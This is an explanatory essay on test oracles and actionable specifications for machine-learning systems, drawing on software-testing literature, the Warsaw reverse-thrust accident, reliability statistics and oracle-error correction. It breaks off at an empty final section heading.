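# Actionable specifications for machine learning: oracles that can be computed, and the difficulty of specifying outputs point by point

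## What makes a specification actionable?

A specification is a statement of what a program must do. Engineers write it before or alongside the code, then check the program's behaviour against it by running tests or proving theorems about the code. To do this, they need a way to decide whether the specification allows a given behaviour, which software engineers call a test oracle, or simply an oracle. A specification is *actionable* when it is precise enough for a computer to detect violations. The term comes from *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* by Goodloe, who works on aircraft software at NASA's Langley Research Center.

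Machine learning makes this arrangement harder to maintain. A learned model is a program whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing it out as rules, often because nobody knows how to write the rules. Testing the model, proving something about it or measuring how often it errs still requires an oracle, and most reasoning about the results assumes that the oracle is never wrong.

### From a need to a program

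A program follows from a need, a requirement and a specification, in that order. The need is what the people affected want from the system, whether or not anyone has written it down. The requirement is a written statement of what must be true in the world once the system is in use. The specification states what the program must do at its inputs and outputs so that the requirement holds. Some textbooks and standards treat "requirement" and "specification" as the same thing, but the distinction is important.

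*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004), a draft textbook chapter that follows the software theorist Michael Jackson, explains that a machine has access to only part of the world. Suppose the requirement is that only authorised people enter a building. A lock can check a typed password but not whether the person typing it is authorised, so the specification has to be about passwords. Meeting that specification satisfies the requirement only if authorised people receive passwords, remember them, and keep them to themselves. Easterbrook calls such facts domain properties. They may hold in an office but fail in a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them. The same program, meeting the same specification, can therefore protect the office but not the care home.

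His second example, also Jackson's, concerns reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing and is dangerous in the air. In simplified form it has four statements:

- Requirement: reverse thrust is available when the aircraft is moving on the runway, and at no other time.
- Specification: reverse thrust is available if and only if the wheel sensors are sending pulses.
- Domain property 1: the sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
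- Domain property 2: the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

The last three together imply the requirement, but domain property 2 is false. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The flight computer did not detect the touchdown, so the pilot could not engage reverse thrust, and the aircraft overran the runway and caught fire, killing two people. Easterbrook notes that several factors contributed. On the simplified account, though, the software followed its specification by withholding reverse thrust when it received no pulses.

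Verification checks whether the program meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification meets the need. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes the software engineer Barry Boehm's well-known version from 1984, in which the verifier asks "am I building the product right?" and the validator asks "am I building the right product?" In NASA's systems engineering handbook, verification proves that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation shows that it achieves its intended purpose in its intended environment. The environment matters, as the care home shows.

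Easterbrook splits each of the two questions into two. Verification covers whether the program meets the specification, and whether the specification, together with the domain properties, delivers the requirement. Validation covers whether the analysts found all the relevant requirements and whether they understood the relevant domain properties. He draws the line there because verification could in principle be objective. If the statements are precise enough, the outcome does not depend on who carries out the check, and a computer might do it. Validation depends on somebody's judgement of what the world is like and what people want, and two competent people can disagree about both, so a computable oracle can contribute only to verification.

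Neither question quite covers behaviour that nobody asked for. *The “Oracle Problem” and Its Impacts in Mixed Reality* (Lehman, 2023), a set of slides from NASA Langley, lists three properties that the US Federal Aviation Administration has put forward for judging systems: intent, correctness and innocuity. Intent and correctness correspond roughly to validation and verification. Innocuity means that any part of the implementation not required by the intended behaviour has no unacceptable impact. A program can satisfy its whole specification and still do something harmful that the specification doesn't mention.

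### Functional correctness, and a hummingbird

Goodloe gives the usual formal definition of a program meeting a specification. Let ψ be a condition on the starting state (the precondition) and φ a condition on the final state (the postcondition). A system *S* is functionally correct if, whenever ψ is true and *S* runs, *S* terminates in a state where φ is true.

This definition requires nothing of the program when ψ is false. If ψ restricts the input to lists of whole numbers, a program that crashes on a list of names does not violate the specification. The definition also requires the program to finish, but no test can directly show that it never will, because a program that has run for an hour may stop a minute later. Testers therefore add a time limit, replacing "terminates" with "terminates within ten seconds", so that anyone can observe when a program fails the condition.

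Once φ defines precisely what the system is to do, engineers can also identify undesired behaviour, which is any run that starts with ψ true but does not end with φ true. If engineers can refine requirements into a specification of this kind, Goodloe calls it actionable. In conventional practice, they then refine it into program logic and then into code, and for civil aircraft they must be able to trace each stage back to the original requirements and safety analyses. Tests, proofs and runtime monitors all use the same φ.

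Goodloe contrasts using machine learning for aircraft collision avoidance with using it to classify pictures of birds. The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu raises an alarm when it detects a potential collision and gives horizontal and vertical manoeuvre guidance. Engineers know how to build such systems by conventional means, so they can write down what the outputs should be like and use the same statements to check a neural network that does the job. The builders of a bird classifier may have many gigabytes of examples, but Goodloe asks what would constitute a specification of a hummingbird or a cardinal.

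The rule that the program must output "hummingbird" if and only if the picture shows a hummingbird is clear and uncontroversial, but in the terms of the previous section it is a requirement, not a specification. It is about a bird, and the program's input is a grid of numbers that record colour and brightness. To turn the requirement into a specification, someone would have to state which grids come from pictures of hummingbirds, and nobody knows how to do that. The corresponding statement for reverse thrust, which related sensor readings to the world, took only two short sentences, one of them false.

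A task is actionable if somebody can state its acceptable outputs in terms of quantities available to a computer, whether the software is conventional or learned. Goodloe mentions aircraft fuel management, where a learned model might replace conventional software simply because it needs fewer computational resources. A learned autopilot may have to stay inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on the map. A monitor can check that in flight by comparing coordinates, but the same kind of monitor cannot check that a classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat.

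### Oracles that a computer can run

The simplest form of a computable oracle is a program *V* that takes an input *x* and the output *y* that the tested program gave for it, and always halts with one of two answers:

*V*(*x*, *y*) = accept or reject.

For the reverse-thrust specification, the input is "pulses" or "no pulses", the output is "available" or "unavailable", and *V* accepts two of the four combinations. *V* is always correct about whether an output meets the specification, but it cannot detect errors in the specification itself. At Warsaw, it would have accepted the combination of no pulses and no reverse thrust, even though the aircraft was on the runway and needed reverse thrust.

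A specification can be precise even if no *V* exists for it. For example, a specification might require a program to read the text of any other program and output "yes" if that program would eventually stop and "no" if it would run for ever. Every output is either right or wrong, yet Alan Turing's 1936 work on computability implies that no program can always halt with the correct verdict on such outputs. Goodloe's definition of "actionable" relies on precision, though he later recommends certain properties because automated tools can detect violations of them. Testing needs this stronger condition, that violations can be detected by computation. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey of the field by Barr, Harman and colleagues, applies the same condition to postconditions written in formal languages. These can serve as test oracles if a computer can evaluate them in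 finite time and somebody has worked out how the specification's abstract terms correspond to the program's concrete output.

Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026), in *Escaping the Quicksand*, give a definition close to *V*. They call a specification "executable as a test oracle" if one can use it to compute whether a given behaviour that the system might exhibit is allowed. This is broader than an oracle on input-output pairs in one respect, since a behaviour can be a whole trace of events, such as the messages that a server exchanged over an hour. The definition also suits specifications that leave the program some freedom, because it concerns which behaviours are *allowed* rather than the one correct answer. It is narrower than Goodloe's notion, on a natural reading, because a specification could support a mathematical proof without providing a procedure for judging a single run.

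An executable specification does not require a specialized language. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod include assertions in ordinary code, preconditions and postconditions, programs that check a trace, and in some cases a reference implementation, which is a second program treated as defining the right behaviour. They exclude prose. Software companies have built most of the world's systems to prose descriptions, but a person has to read such a description and work out the expected result of each test by hand. With an executable specification, a computer can generate thousands of inputs and check every result. When the code and the specification disagree, either may be wrong, and Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod recommend using these disagreements to correct both.

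Sorting shows how a computable oracle works in detail, and how little it takes to spoil one. The program receives a finite list of whole numbers and must return the same numbers in ascending order. For an input list *x* and an output list *y*, the oracle runs two tests:

1. Order: no number in *y* is larger than the number that follows it.
2. Rearrangement: every number occurs in *y* exactly as many times as it occurs in *x*.

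For the input [3, 1, 2], the output [1, 2, 3] passes both the order test and the rearrangement test. The output [1, 3, 2] fails the order test because 3 comes before 2. The output [1, 2] passes the order test but fails the rearrangement test because the 3 is missing.

Without the rearrangement test, the specification only requires the output to be in order. The outputs [1, 2] and [7, 8, 9] both pass, whatever the input. So does the empty list, since it has no pair of numbers out of order. A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list will pass every test based on this specification, and a mathematician could prove that it meets the specification. Verification has then succeeded even though validation has failed, and more testing against the same oracle will never reveal the failure.

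Barr and colleagues compare an oracle with an idealised "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer. An oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is right, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is right. Against the full sorting specification, the order test alone is complete, because every correctly sorted list passes it, but it is badly unsound.

Oracles of that sort are still useful, and often they are all a tester has. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, gives the example of a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. A tester can assert that any year the function classifies as a leap year is divisible by 4. If the function classifies 2023 as a leap year, the assertion exposes the fault. If it classifies 1900 as one, the assertion misses the mistake, because 1900 is divisible by 4 but was not a leap year. If the function classifies 2024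 as a non-leap year, which is also wrong, the assertion doesn't apply.

The word "partial" covers this case and a slightly different one. Barr and colleagues define a test oracle as a partial function from observed behaviour to true or false, which means that it returns no verdict for some behaviours. If a tester knows the right answers for only twenty inputs, the tester's oracle returns no verdict on the rest. The order test for sorting always returns a verdict, but its "accept" means only that it found nothing wrong. Treating a missing verdict or a weak "accept" as a finding of correctness makes a program look better than it is. A partial oracle can still be a program that always halts, provided that it can return "no verdict" as a third answer and that whoever counts the results keeps those cases separate.

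A computable oracle is useful largely because it is often easier to build than the program it tests, since checking an answer can take less work than finding one. The difference is modest for sorting. Sorting a million numbers by comparing them in pairs takes more than 18 million comparisons in the worst case, whereas checking that the result is in order takes 999,999, plus a tally to confirm that it is a rearrangement of the original numbers. The difference is much larger for factoring. No known method can feasibly factor some very large numbers on ordinary computers, but checking a proposed pair of factors takes one multiplication, even if they have hundreds of digits. For example, multiplying 83 by 97 confirms that they are factors of 8,051.

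Mathematical proof is similar. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod point out that small "prover kernels" can check proofs written by an AI system. These simple programs confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. The reader has to trust the kernel but can ignore where the proof came from. However, the kernel cannot check whether the theorem was the one that mattered, which is the same problem as with the empty list.

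Other tasks are harder to check. If a program claims to have found the shortest route through fifty cities, an oracle can quickly confirm that the route visits each of them, but confirming that no shorter route exists takes, as far as anyone knows, about as much work as finding the shortest route. Sometimes that much work is feasible. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) describes tests of a language model that answers questions about a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a system whose actions have chance outcomes. A model checker, which is a program that computes exact properties of such models, ranks the available actions in a given state, and another program compares the language model's answer with the result. The oracle can solve this problem itself because the questions are about a formal model that the checker can read in full,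 whereas a question about a photograph comes with no such model.

### Where verdicts come from

Barr and colleagues sort oracles into four groups by the source of the verdict, and Lehman presents the same groups as an order of preference for engineers.

A *specified* oracle comes from a formal specification, as the sorting oracle does. A *derived* oracle comes from other material, such as documentation, an earlier version of the program or a record of its past runs. For example, a regression test reports a failure when today's release gives a different result from last month's. If last month's result was wrong, the test counts the old fault as correct behaviour. An *implicit* oracle relies on what is nearly always a fault in any program, above all a crash. It is easy to apply and needs no knowledge of the task, so testers can run a program on many random inputs and check whether it crashes.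 But it misses faults that don't cause a crash, such as a sorting program returning the empty list. A crash may also be the desired outcome when the program being tested is itself a tool for finding crashes.

When none of these is available, a *human* oracle has to look at the output and decide. People bring knowledge that nobody has written down, and in that respect a human oracle can be closer to the need than any formal specification. But people are slow and make mistakes. Barr and colleagues report a study by Staats and others on Daikon, a tool that uses a program's runs to propose rules the program seems to obey. People then had to separate the correct rules from the incorrect ones, and for a set of Java programs they misclassified half of the incorrect ones. Different people also don't always apply the same standard. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*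 (2025) objects to the common assumption that a software system has a single true oracle, perhaps an unknown one, because one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's. For practical purposes, it treats the person who wrote a code change as the judge of tests on that change, which makes the oracle definite but not necessarily right about the need.

The amount of research on each kind of oracle has followed the order of preference. Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on test oracles from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 concerned specified oracles, 245 derived oracles and 76 implicit oracles. The other 56 were about how to cope without an automatic oracle, which is the position of most testers in industry, according to the survey.

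Some programs lack even a human oracle. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described "non-testable" programs, among them those "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". If a physicist writes a simulation because no one can calculate the result by hand, no one can check the result by looking at it. Davis and Weyuker proposed a *pseudo-oracle*, a second program written for the same task by a separate team. Testers run both programs on the same inputs and investigate any disagreement. The two programs can still agree on a wrong answer, because independent implementations can contain the same errors, as *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) notes, citing work by Knight and Leveson from 1986.

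*Software Testing for Machine Learning* classes learned models as non-testable programs because they have no defined expected values to compare their outputs with. It attributes much of this to non-determinism, since a system that keeps learning may respond differently to the same input later. Non-determinism does make testing harder, but it does not seem to be the root of the problem. Even if the bird classifier were frozen so that it always gave the same picture the same label, there would still be no formula to determine which label is right.

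The bird classifier also differs from the simulation run by Weyuker's physicist, because no one knows the simulation's right output, whereas a birdwatcher can name the bird in most of the pictures. Lehman's slides describe learned systems as answers to problems that people cannot solve by hand and that have no formal specification. For many perception tasks, only the second condition holds, since people can solve them one picture at a time but cannot write down how. Supervised learning is attractive for these tasks because a human oracle is available, at a cost per picture, while a specified oracle is not.

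### Examples in place of a specification

In supervised learning, engineers start with a collection of inputs paired with the desired outputs, such as a hundred thousand photographs, each labelled with the name of the bird that a person saw in it. They choose a type of model, usually a neural network, which computes its output from the input using many adjustable numbers called parameters. They also choose settings called hyperparameters, which govern how training proceeds. The parameters start with arbitrary values, so the model's first outputs are more or less random. An optimisation algorithm then repeatedly compares the model's outputs with the labels and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the mismatch. The aim is for the model to *generalise*, that is, to give the right output for pictures outside the collection. Engineers usually hold back some of the labelled pictures from training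 and test the model on them afterwards.

In a conventional project, engineers refine requirements into a specification and the specification into code. In machine learning, they go straight from the requirement ("name the bird") to a set of examples, and an optimiser fits a model to them, so no one writes φ. Goodloe writes that "the data is the algorithm", and adds that for perception tasks a large data set is the only form of specification.

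The data set can be treated as a specification with a very simple oracle. For each labelled picture, *V* accepts the recorded label and rejects every other. *V* is computable and fast, but it is a partial oracle in the strict sense because it is undefined for pictures outside the set, which include almost all of those the model will process in use. For pictures in the set, *V* repeats what some human oracle decided earlier, including any mistakes.

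As in the sorting example, a specification with a gap allows absurd programs. Imagine a program that stores the hundred thousand photographs with their labels, returns the stored label whenever it is given one of them again, and labels everything else "cardinal". It satisfies this specification without a single error. Nobody would want it, because people need a classifier to work on new pictures, and the data set doesn't specify labels for those. Testing on held-back photographs would expose this program, unless its builder had stored those as well. But the held-back set is also a finite list of labelled pictures, and it doesn't specify labels for any others. Goodloe concludes that such a test can support, at best, a statistical argument about how the model responds to inputs it has not seen.

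## What does assuming a perfect oracle allow one to conclude?

A statistical argument about unseen pictures is only as reliable as the marking of the test pictures. If a test photograph of a bird has the wrong label, the test penalizes a model that names the bird correctly and rewards one that repeats the labeller's mistake. Assuming a perfect oracle, one whose verdict is always right, sets this problem aside.

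### Right about what?

Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, give a formal definition. Let *o*(*t*, *p*) mean that the oracle passes program *p* on test *t*, and let corr(*t*, *p*, *s*) mean that *p* really does behave on *t* as specification *s* demands. The oracle is perfect for *p* and *s* if, for every test *t*,

*o*(*t*, *p*) ⇔ corr(*t*, *p*, *s*).

In other words, the oracle is both sound and complete.

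What a perfect oracle allows one to conclude then depends on what *s* is. Staats and colleagues take *s* to be the true, idealised account of what the software should do, and they think it quite likely that the written requirements differ from it. Their perfect oracle is therefore right about what the software should do. Other authors judge software against a written specification. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, call software correct or incorrect "with respect to its specification", and an oracle is perfect in that sense if it applies the specification without error.

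The reverse-thrust oracle is perfect relative to its specification but, as the Warsaw accident showed, not relative to what is actually needed. The two standards can also differ in minor ways. Staats and colleagues mention an oracle that expects 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334, even though 1.3334 is accurate enough for the application.

Engineers can often build an oracle that is perfect relative to a specification by writing the specification so that a computer can evaluate it. They have no comparable method for building an oracle that is perfect relative to what users need. Barr and colleagues say that nobody can know their "ground truth" oracle except in the most trivial cases. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls an oracle that simply tells you whether the program passed "a myth". A tester who trusts such an oracle may miss a real fault because the oracle is unsound,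 or raise a false alarm about correct behaviour because it is incomplete.

### What a passed test shows

If the oracle is sound, a pass shows that the program's output is right for that input, but shows nothing about any other input. Staats and colleagues point out that testers need a sound oracle even to conclude that a program is correct on the tests it has passed, and that sound oracles are rare in practice. Many oracles check only some of a program's outputs and miss faults in the rest. Earlier theory often left out the oracle. Gourlay's framework, which Staats and colleagues extend, required only that a correct program pass every test, a requirement met even by an oracle that passes every program.

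Getting from the tested inputs to all inputs takes a further assumption, this time about the program. Bernot, in *Testing Against Formal Specifications*, wants testers to write it down. His theory grew out of work with Marie-Claude Gaudel and others in France on deriving tests from formal specifications. It treats a testing effort as a triple (*H*, *T*, *O*), where *T* is the set of tests, *O* is the oracle and *H* is a set of hypotheses about the program. The tester should choose them so that

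*H* + success of *T* via *O* ⇔ correctness.

"Success" means the program passes every test in *T*, and "correctness" means it satisfies the formal specification, so Bernot's theory concerns the specification and not the need.

The tester can choose hypotheses of any strength, but weaker ones require more tests. If *H* is "the program is correct", the tester needs no tests. Bernot calls this the lazy example. If *H* is little more than the assumption that the program provides the operations named in the specification, *T* has to include every possible input, and there are usually infinitely many. Real testing falls between these two extremes.

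Bernot's worked case is a program that inserts a number *n* into a sorted list. One rule in the specification covers lists whose first number *m* is smaller than *n*. The result must start with *m*, followed by whatever results from inserting *n* into the rest of the list. Two kinds of hypothesis make the infinitely many instances of this rule manageable:

- *Regularity*: if the rule holds for all short lists, it holds for all lists. The tester then needs to try only cases where the rest of the list contains zero, one or two numbers.
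- *Uniformity*: if the rule holds for one choice of numbers in a group, it holds for every choice in that group. Up to four numbers are involved (*m*, *n* and the two in the rest of the list), and four different numbers can stand in 24 orders of size, so the tester picks one example of each order.

Bernot admits that both hypotheses may seem unreasonable. He argues that testers rely on such assumptions anyway, and that stating them lets other people object. A program that mishandles lists of more than 65,535 numbers would pass all of these tests, and the regularity hypothesis would be the assumption to check.

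For the bird classifier, it is hard to say how to group photographs so that one correct answer in a group implies that the others are correct. Goodloe notes that small changes to an image, which people may not notice, can change a neural network's answer. A group such as photographs of hummingbirds at a feeder in good light may therefore not be uniform, even if the pictures are nearly identical.

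Bernot's equivalence also needs an oracle that can decide every test in *T* and is "valid" and "unbiased", his terms for sound and complete. Even a full formal specification doesn't guarantee such an oracle. His example is a stack, a store that returns the most recently added item first. A program may keep the items in an array and count how many are in use. Pushing a 3 onto an empty stack and then removing it leaves the 3 in the array but returns the count to zero, so for any user the stack is empty. An oracle that compared arrays would raise a false alarm. It seems better to compare what a user can observe: the heights of the two stacks, then their top items, then each item exposed as the oracle removes the one above it.

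Bernot constructs a bug that this oracle never catches. The faulty program returns the height of the stack instead of its top item whenever the user has pushed exactly one item since the last removal. The oracle only reads and removes items, so it never triggers the bug and accepts two stacks as equal even though they will behave differently after the next push. Trying every possible sequence of operations would expose the difference, but there are infinitely many.

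One remedy is to add the oracle's assumption to *H*, in this case that two stacks are equal if they agree in height and in the items removed from them. The equivalence still holds, but anyone claiming that the program is correct must now defend that assumption too. Bernot does not favor this remedy in practice. He reports that for specifications of realistic size, the comparisons become so numerous and complicated that they offer almost as many opportunities for error as the program under test. He would prefer designers to plan the equality checks from the specification stage and to prove them correct instead of testing them.

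### Proof needs the oracle to be right everywhere

In a proof, a condition on inputs and outputs does the oracle's job. Suppose a neural network computes the output *N*(*x*) for each input *x* in a bounded set *D*. In Goodloe's formulation, the goal is to show that

φ(*x*, *N*(*x*)) holds for every *x* in *D*.

A successful proof covers all of *D* without sampling, so it does not need the regularity and uniformity hypotheses, but it requires more of φ. A tester needs correct verdicts on a few thousand outputs, and a person can recheck any that seem odd. Someone who relies on a proof needs φ to be right at every point of *D*, including points that nobody will examine. A proof against a faulty φ, such as the order test alone, can be valid and still worthless. Better proof tools would neither correct a faulty φ nor supply one for hummingbirds.

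The choice of *D* is an assumption too. Bernot remarks, without giving data, that more than half of the factorial programs that people have "proved" accept negative numbers and then run for ever. The factorial of a whole number *n* is 1 × 2 × … × *n*, and the people who wrote those proofs presumably did not consider inputs such as −4.

### Measuring how often a model is wrong

Hardly anyone expects a bird classifier to be right about every picture. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, observe that failures of learned models are "too easy to find" for perfection to be a plausible aim in real applications. The more useful question is how often the model fails. They define its error as

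*G* = Σ 1[*N*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)] × *O*ₚ(*x*),

where the sum runs over every possible input *x*. Here *N*(*x*) is the model's output and *f*(*x*) is the right output, given by a "ground truth" function *f*. The term in square brackets counts 1 if the two differ and 0 if they agree. *O*ₚ(*x*) is the operational profile, the probability that *x* is the input that occurs in use. *G* is therefore the error rate, the total probability of all the inputs on which the model is wrong.

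The same model can have very different error rates in different places. Suppose it mislabels every picture taken at dusk and no others. In a park where 1% of the pictures are taken at dusk, its error rate is 1%. At a feeder where birds gather in the evening and 30% of the pictures are taken at dusk, it is 30%.

Bensalem and colleagues equate *G* with the *probability of failure on demand*, a reliability measure in the international safety standard IEC 61508. This is the expected probability that a system fails on a random demand. Engineers can then compare a learned component with conventional ones on a familiar scale, but equating the two measures treats every wrong output as a failure and weights all failures equally. For a car's camera, mistaking a van for a lorry adds as much to *G* as mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow.

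Nobody can calculate *G* directly for a perception task, because nobody can write down *f*. Instead, testers draw inputs from the operational profile, run the model and count how many outputs the oracle rejects. If it rejects 30 out of 1,000, they estimate the error rate at 3%. If the oracle is perfect, meaning it rejects an output exactly when *N*(*x*) differs from *f*(*x*), the only inaccuracy in this estimate is sampling error, which a larger sample reduces. A larger sample does not correct for an oracle's systematic mistakes, which need separate corrections.

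The formula also assumes that each input has exactly one right output, which is hard to reconcile with Bensalem and colleagues' own analysis. They divide *G* into three parts. The estimation error is the gap between the trained network and the best network with the same architecture. The approximation error is the gap between that network and the best possible classifier. The Bayes error is the error that no classifier can avoid, and they say that it is above zero when one person labels an image *y*₁ and others label it *y*₂. But if *f* gave a single right answer for each image, a classifier that computed *f* would never be wrong, and the Bayes error would be zero. When labellers disagree, the labels don't come from any such function, so someone has to choose whose answer counts before "error rate" has a definite meaning.

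### When every test passes

Suppose that a model has an error rate of *p* and that testers draw *n* inputs independently. The chance that it gets a given input right is 1 − *p*, so the chance that it gets all *n* right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most *p*, testers need enough passes for this chance to be 5% or less:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

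| Error rate to rule out | Tests needed, all passing |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 |
| 0.000000001 | about 3 billion |

As a rule of thumb, *n* is about 3 divided by *p*. The 95% describes the test procedure rather than the particular model. If the true error rate were above 0.001, fewer than 5% of test runs of this length would finish without a failure.

The calculation takes one line, but the claim rests on several assumptions:

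- The draws are independent. Three thousand consecutive frames from one video are much weaker evidence than three thousand pictures from different days.
- The inputs come from the right profile. If all the pictures come from midday, the result doesn't support any claim about dusk.
- The model stays the same. Retraining produces a different function, and the count starts again from zero. This is awkward for learned components, whose engineering Bensalem and colleagues describe as iterative and aimed at continuous improvement.
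- The oracle is perfect, or at least sound. A false alarm can't make a failure-free result look better than it should, since any rejection would end the run of passes. A missed error can.

If the oracle is unsound, the true error rate can be as high as 1 even when every test passes. For example, the sorting program that always returns the empty list passes all 2,995 tests when the order test is the only oracle. The formula then gives an error rate of at most 0.001 with 95% confidence. The true error rate is the probability that the input list is not empty, which is close to 1 in most uses.

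The same weakness affects arguments from experience. Suppose a supplier says that a component has run for 100,000 hours without a reported failure. The oracle here is whoever would have noticed and reported a failure. If the component sometimes returns a slightly wrong value that no one checks, it can be faulty even though no one has reported a failure.

### Failure rates too low to test

Even with a perfect oracle, testing has a limit. Butler and Finelli, both at NASA Langley, examined systems whose failure could kill people, for which engineers have traditionally required a failure probability of between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ on missions of one to ten hours. If a program receives *K* inputs an hour and fails on each with probability *p*, the probability of at least one failure in *t* hours is

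1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*).

One can also calculate how long testers would wait for a failure. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission corresponds to an average of about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers running one copy of the system would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten. A single failure would also be poor statistical evidence. A flight control system that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability per input of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. By the formula above, ruling out anything higher with 95% confidence would take about 10¹⁵ passing tests, or 3.4 million years in real time.

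Butler and Finelli consider several ways around this, including running the tests faster than real time, which would work for a slow system. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would fall to 1.32 years. But a flight control system receives ten inputs a second, so tests of that length would run no faster than real time. They also note that a tester has to determine whether each answer is correct, so a test often takes much longer than running the program. Even a perfect oracle would be useless for a billion tests if it needed a minute for each verdict.

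Another idea is to extrapolate from how much a program improves as its bugs are fixed. In Nagel and Skrivan's data, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.00077 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Engineers could instead have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, far more errors coincided than independence would predict. To show that coincident errors are rare enough, testers would have to observe the voting system for as long as they would a single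 program.

Butler and Finelli conclude that statistical methods cannot feasibly establish such low failure rates. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly finds that the reliability levels one can scientifically justify are "relatively modest". Proof could in principle avoid this limit, since it doesn't depend on waiting for failures. Bensalem and colleagues think that the availability of specifications lets engineers achieve ultra-high reliability in conventional systems, though with difficulty. They consider it unlikely for learned models, partly because these lack specifications.

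### An oracle that is nearly perfect

The model checker in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, by Gross and Spieker, is nearly a perfect oracle relative to a specification. Researchers have begun using language models to explain why an automated agent chose a particular action, and they usually have people or another language model judge the explanations. Gross and Spieker instead test whether the language model gets right the facts that a correct explanation would depend on.

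Gross and Spieker use seven small environments, including a slippery four-by-four grid with holes, the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, and the control of a dam's water level. For each state, the model checker Storm computes the best achievable probability of reaching the goal and the value of every available action. A test might describe the grid, give the agent's position and ask the language model to rank the moves up, down, left and right. Other questions concern the probability of success, which of two states is safer, or whether a group of states includes a dead end. The questions fall into ten categories, with up to 20 test states in each. Gross and Spieker choose states they expect to be difficult, such as those in which few of the available actions are optimal.

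They tested three open-weight language models, taking one answer per question. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3.5 averaged 0.85, Gemma 4 31B averaged 0.70 and the much smaller Gemma 3 1B averaged 0.43. Random answers averaged 0.51. The smallest model did worse than chance only on the difficult states. On randomly chosen ones it scored 0.55, against 0.54 for random answers.

These results don't depend on any labeller's opinion. If Storm works properly, its values are right for every state, including states that a person would find hard to judge. The remaining weak point is the step that turns a value into a score. Gross and Spieker say that an answer to the probability question counts as correct only if it equals Storm's value, and that scores are the fraction of tests passed. But random answers scored between 0.40 and 0.75 on that question, which is hard to reconcile with exact matching, so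 the published scores probably include some partial credit.

The oracle is much further from perfect when judged against what a person asking for an explanation needs, which is to know why this agent did what it did. The test questions concern the best possible behaviour in the environment, not any particular agent, and the language model answers in a fixed format instead of writing an explanation. Gross and Spieker therefore treat passing as a necessary condition for faithful explanations, not a sufficient one. They also suggest that the scores indicate how far to trust the same language models in settings that have no formal model and hence no oracle. In Bernot's terms, this is a uniformity hypothesis, because it assumes that results from seven small environments hold for all the others. Gross and Spieker acknowledge that their conclusions may not carry over to larger tasks.

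## How far do oracle mistakes distort a measured error rate?

Few oracles are as close to perfect as a model checker working on a formal model. The verdicts on most learned models come from labels or tests that people wrote, and some of those are wrong. The distortion in the measured error rate depends on how often the oracle rejects correct outputs, how often it accepts wrong ones, and how rare wrong outputs are.

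### The observed rate

Let *e* be the model's true error rate. Let *s* be the share of the model's wrong outputs that the oracle rejects, and *c* the share of its right outputs that the oracle accepts. A perfect oracle has *s* = *c* = 1. "Right" can mean that an output meets the specification or that it meets the need, as long as all three definitions use the same meaning.

The oracle may reject an output because the output is wrong and the oracle notices, which has probability *s* × *e*. It may also reject a right output by mistake, which has probability (1 − *c*)(1 − *e*). The observed rate *q*, the share of outputs that the oracle rejects, is the sum:

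*q* = *s* × *e* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *e*).

Collecting the terms in *e* gives *q* = (1 − *c*) + *e*(*s* + *c* − 1), so anyone who knows *s* and *c* can work back to the true rate:

*e* = (*q* − (1 − *c*)) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. They call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and call *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (2026). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction to language models that grade other models' answers.

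Suppose that a model has a true error rate of 0.1%, and that its oracle has *s* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.99. That sounds like a good oracle. Out of 100,000 outputs, one would expect:

| | Oracle rejects | Oracle accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Right outputs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

The observed rate is about 1.09%, eleven times the true rate of 0.1%, and only about 9% of the flagged failures are real. False alarms dominate because there are 999 right outputs for every wrong one. If the developers make the model ten times better, with a true error rate of 0.01%, the observed rate falls only from 1.09% to 1.01%. The same oracle would distort the measurement much less for a poor model. If the true error rate were 20%, the observed rate would be 19.8%.

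### When the correction is unstable

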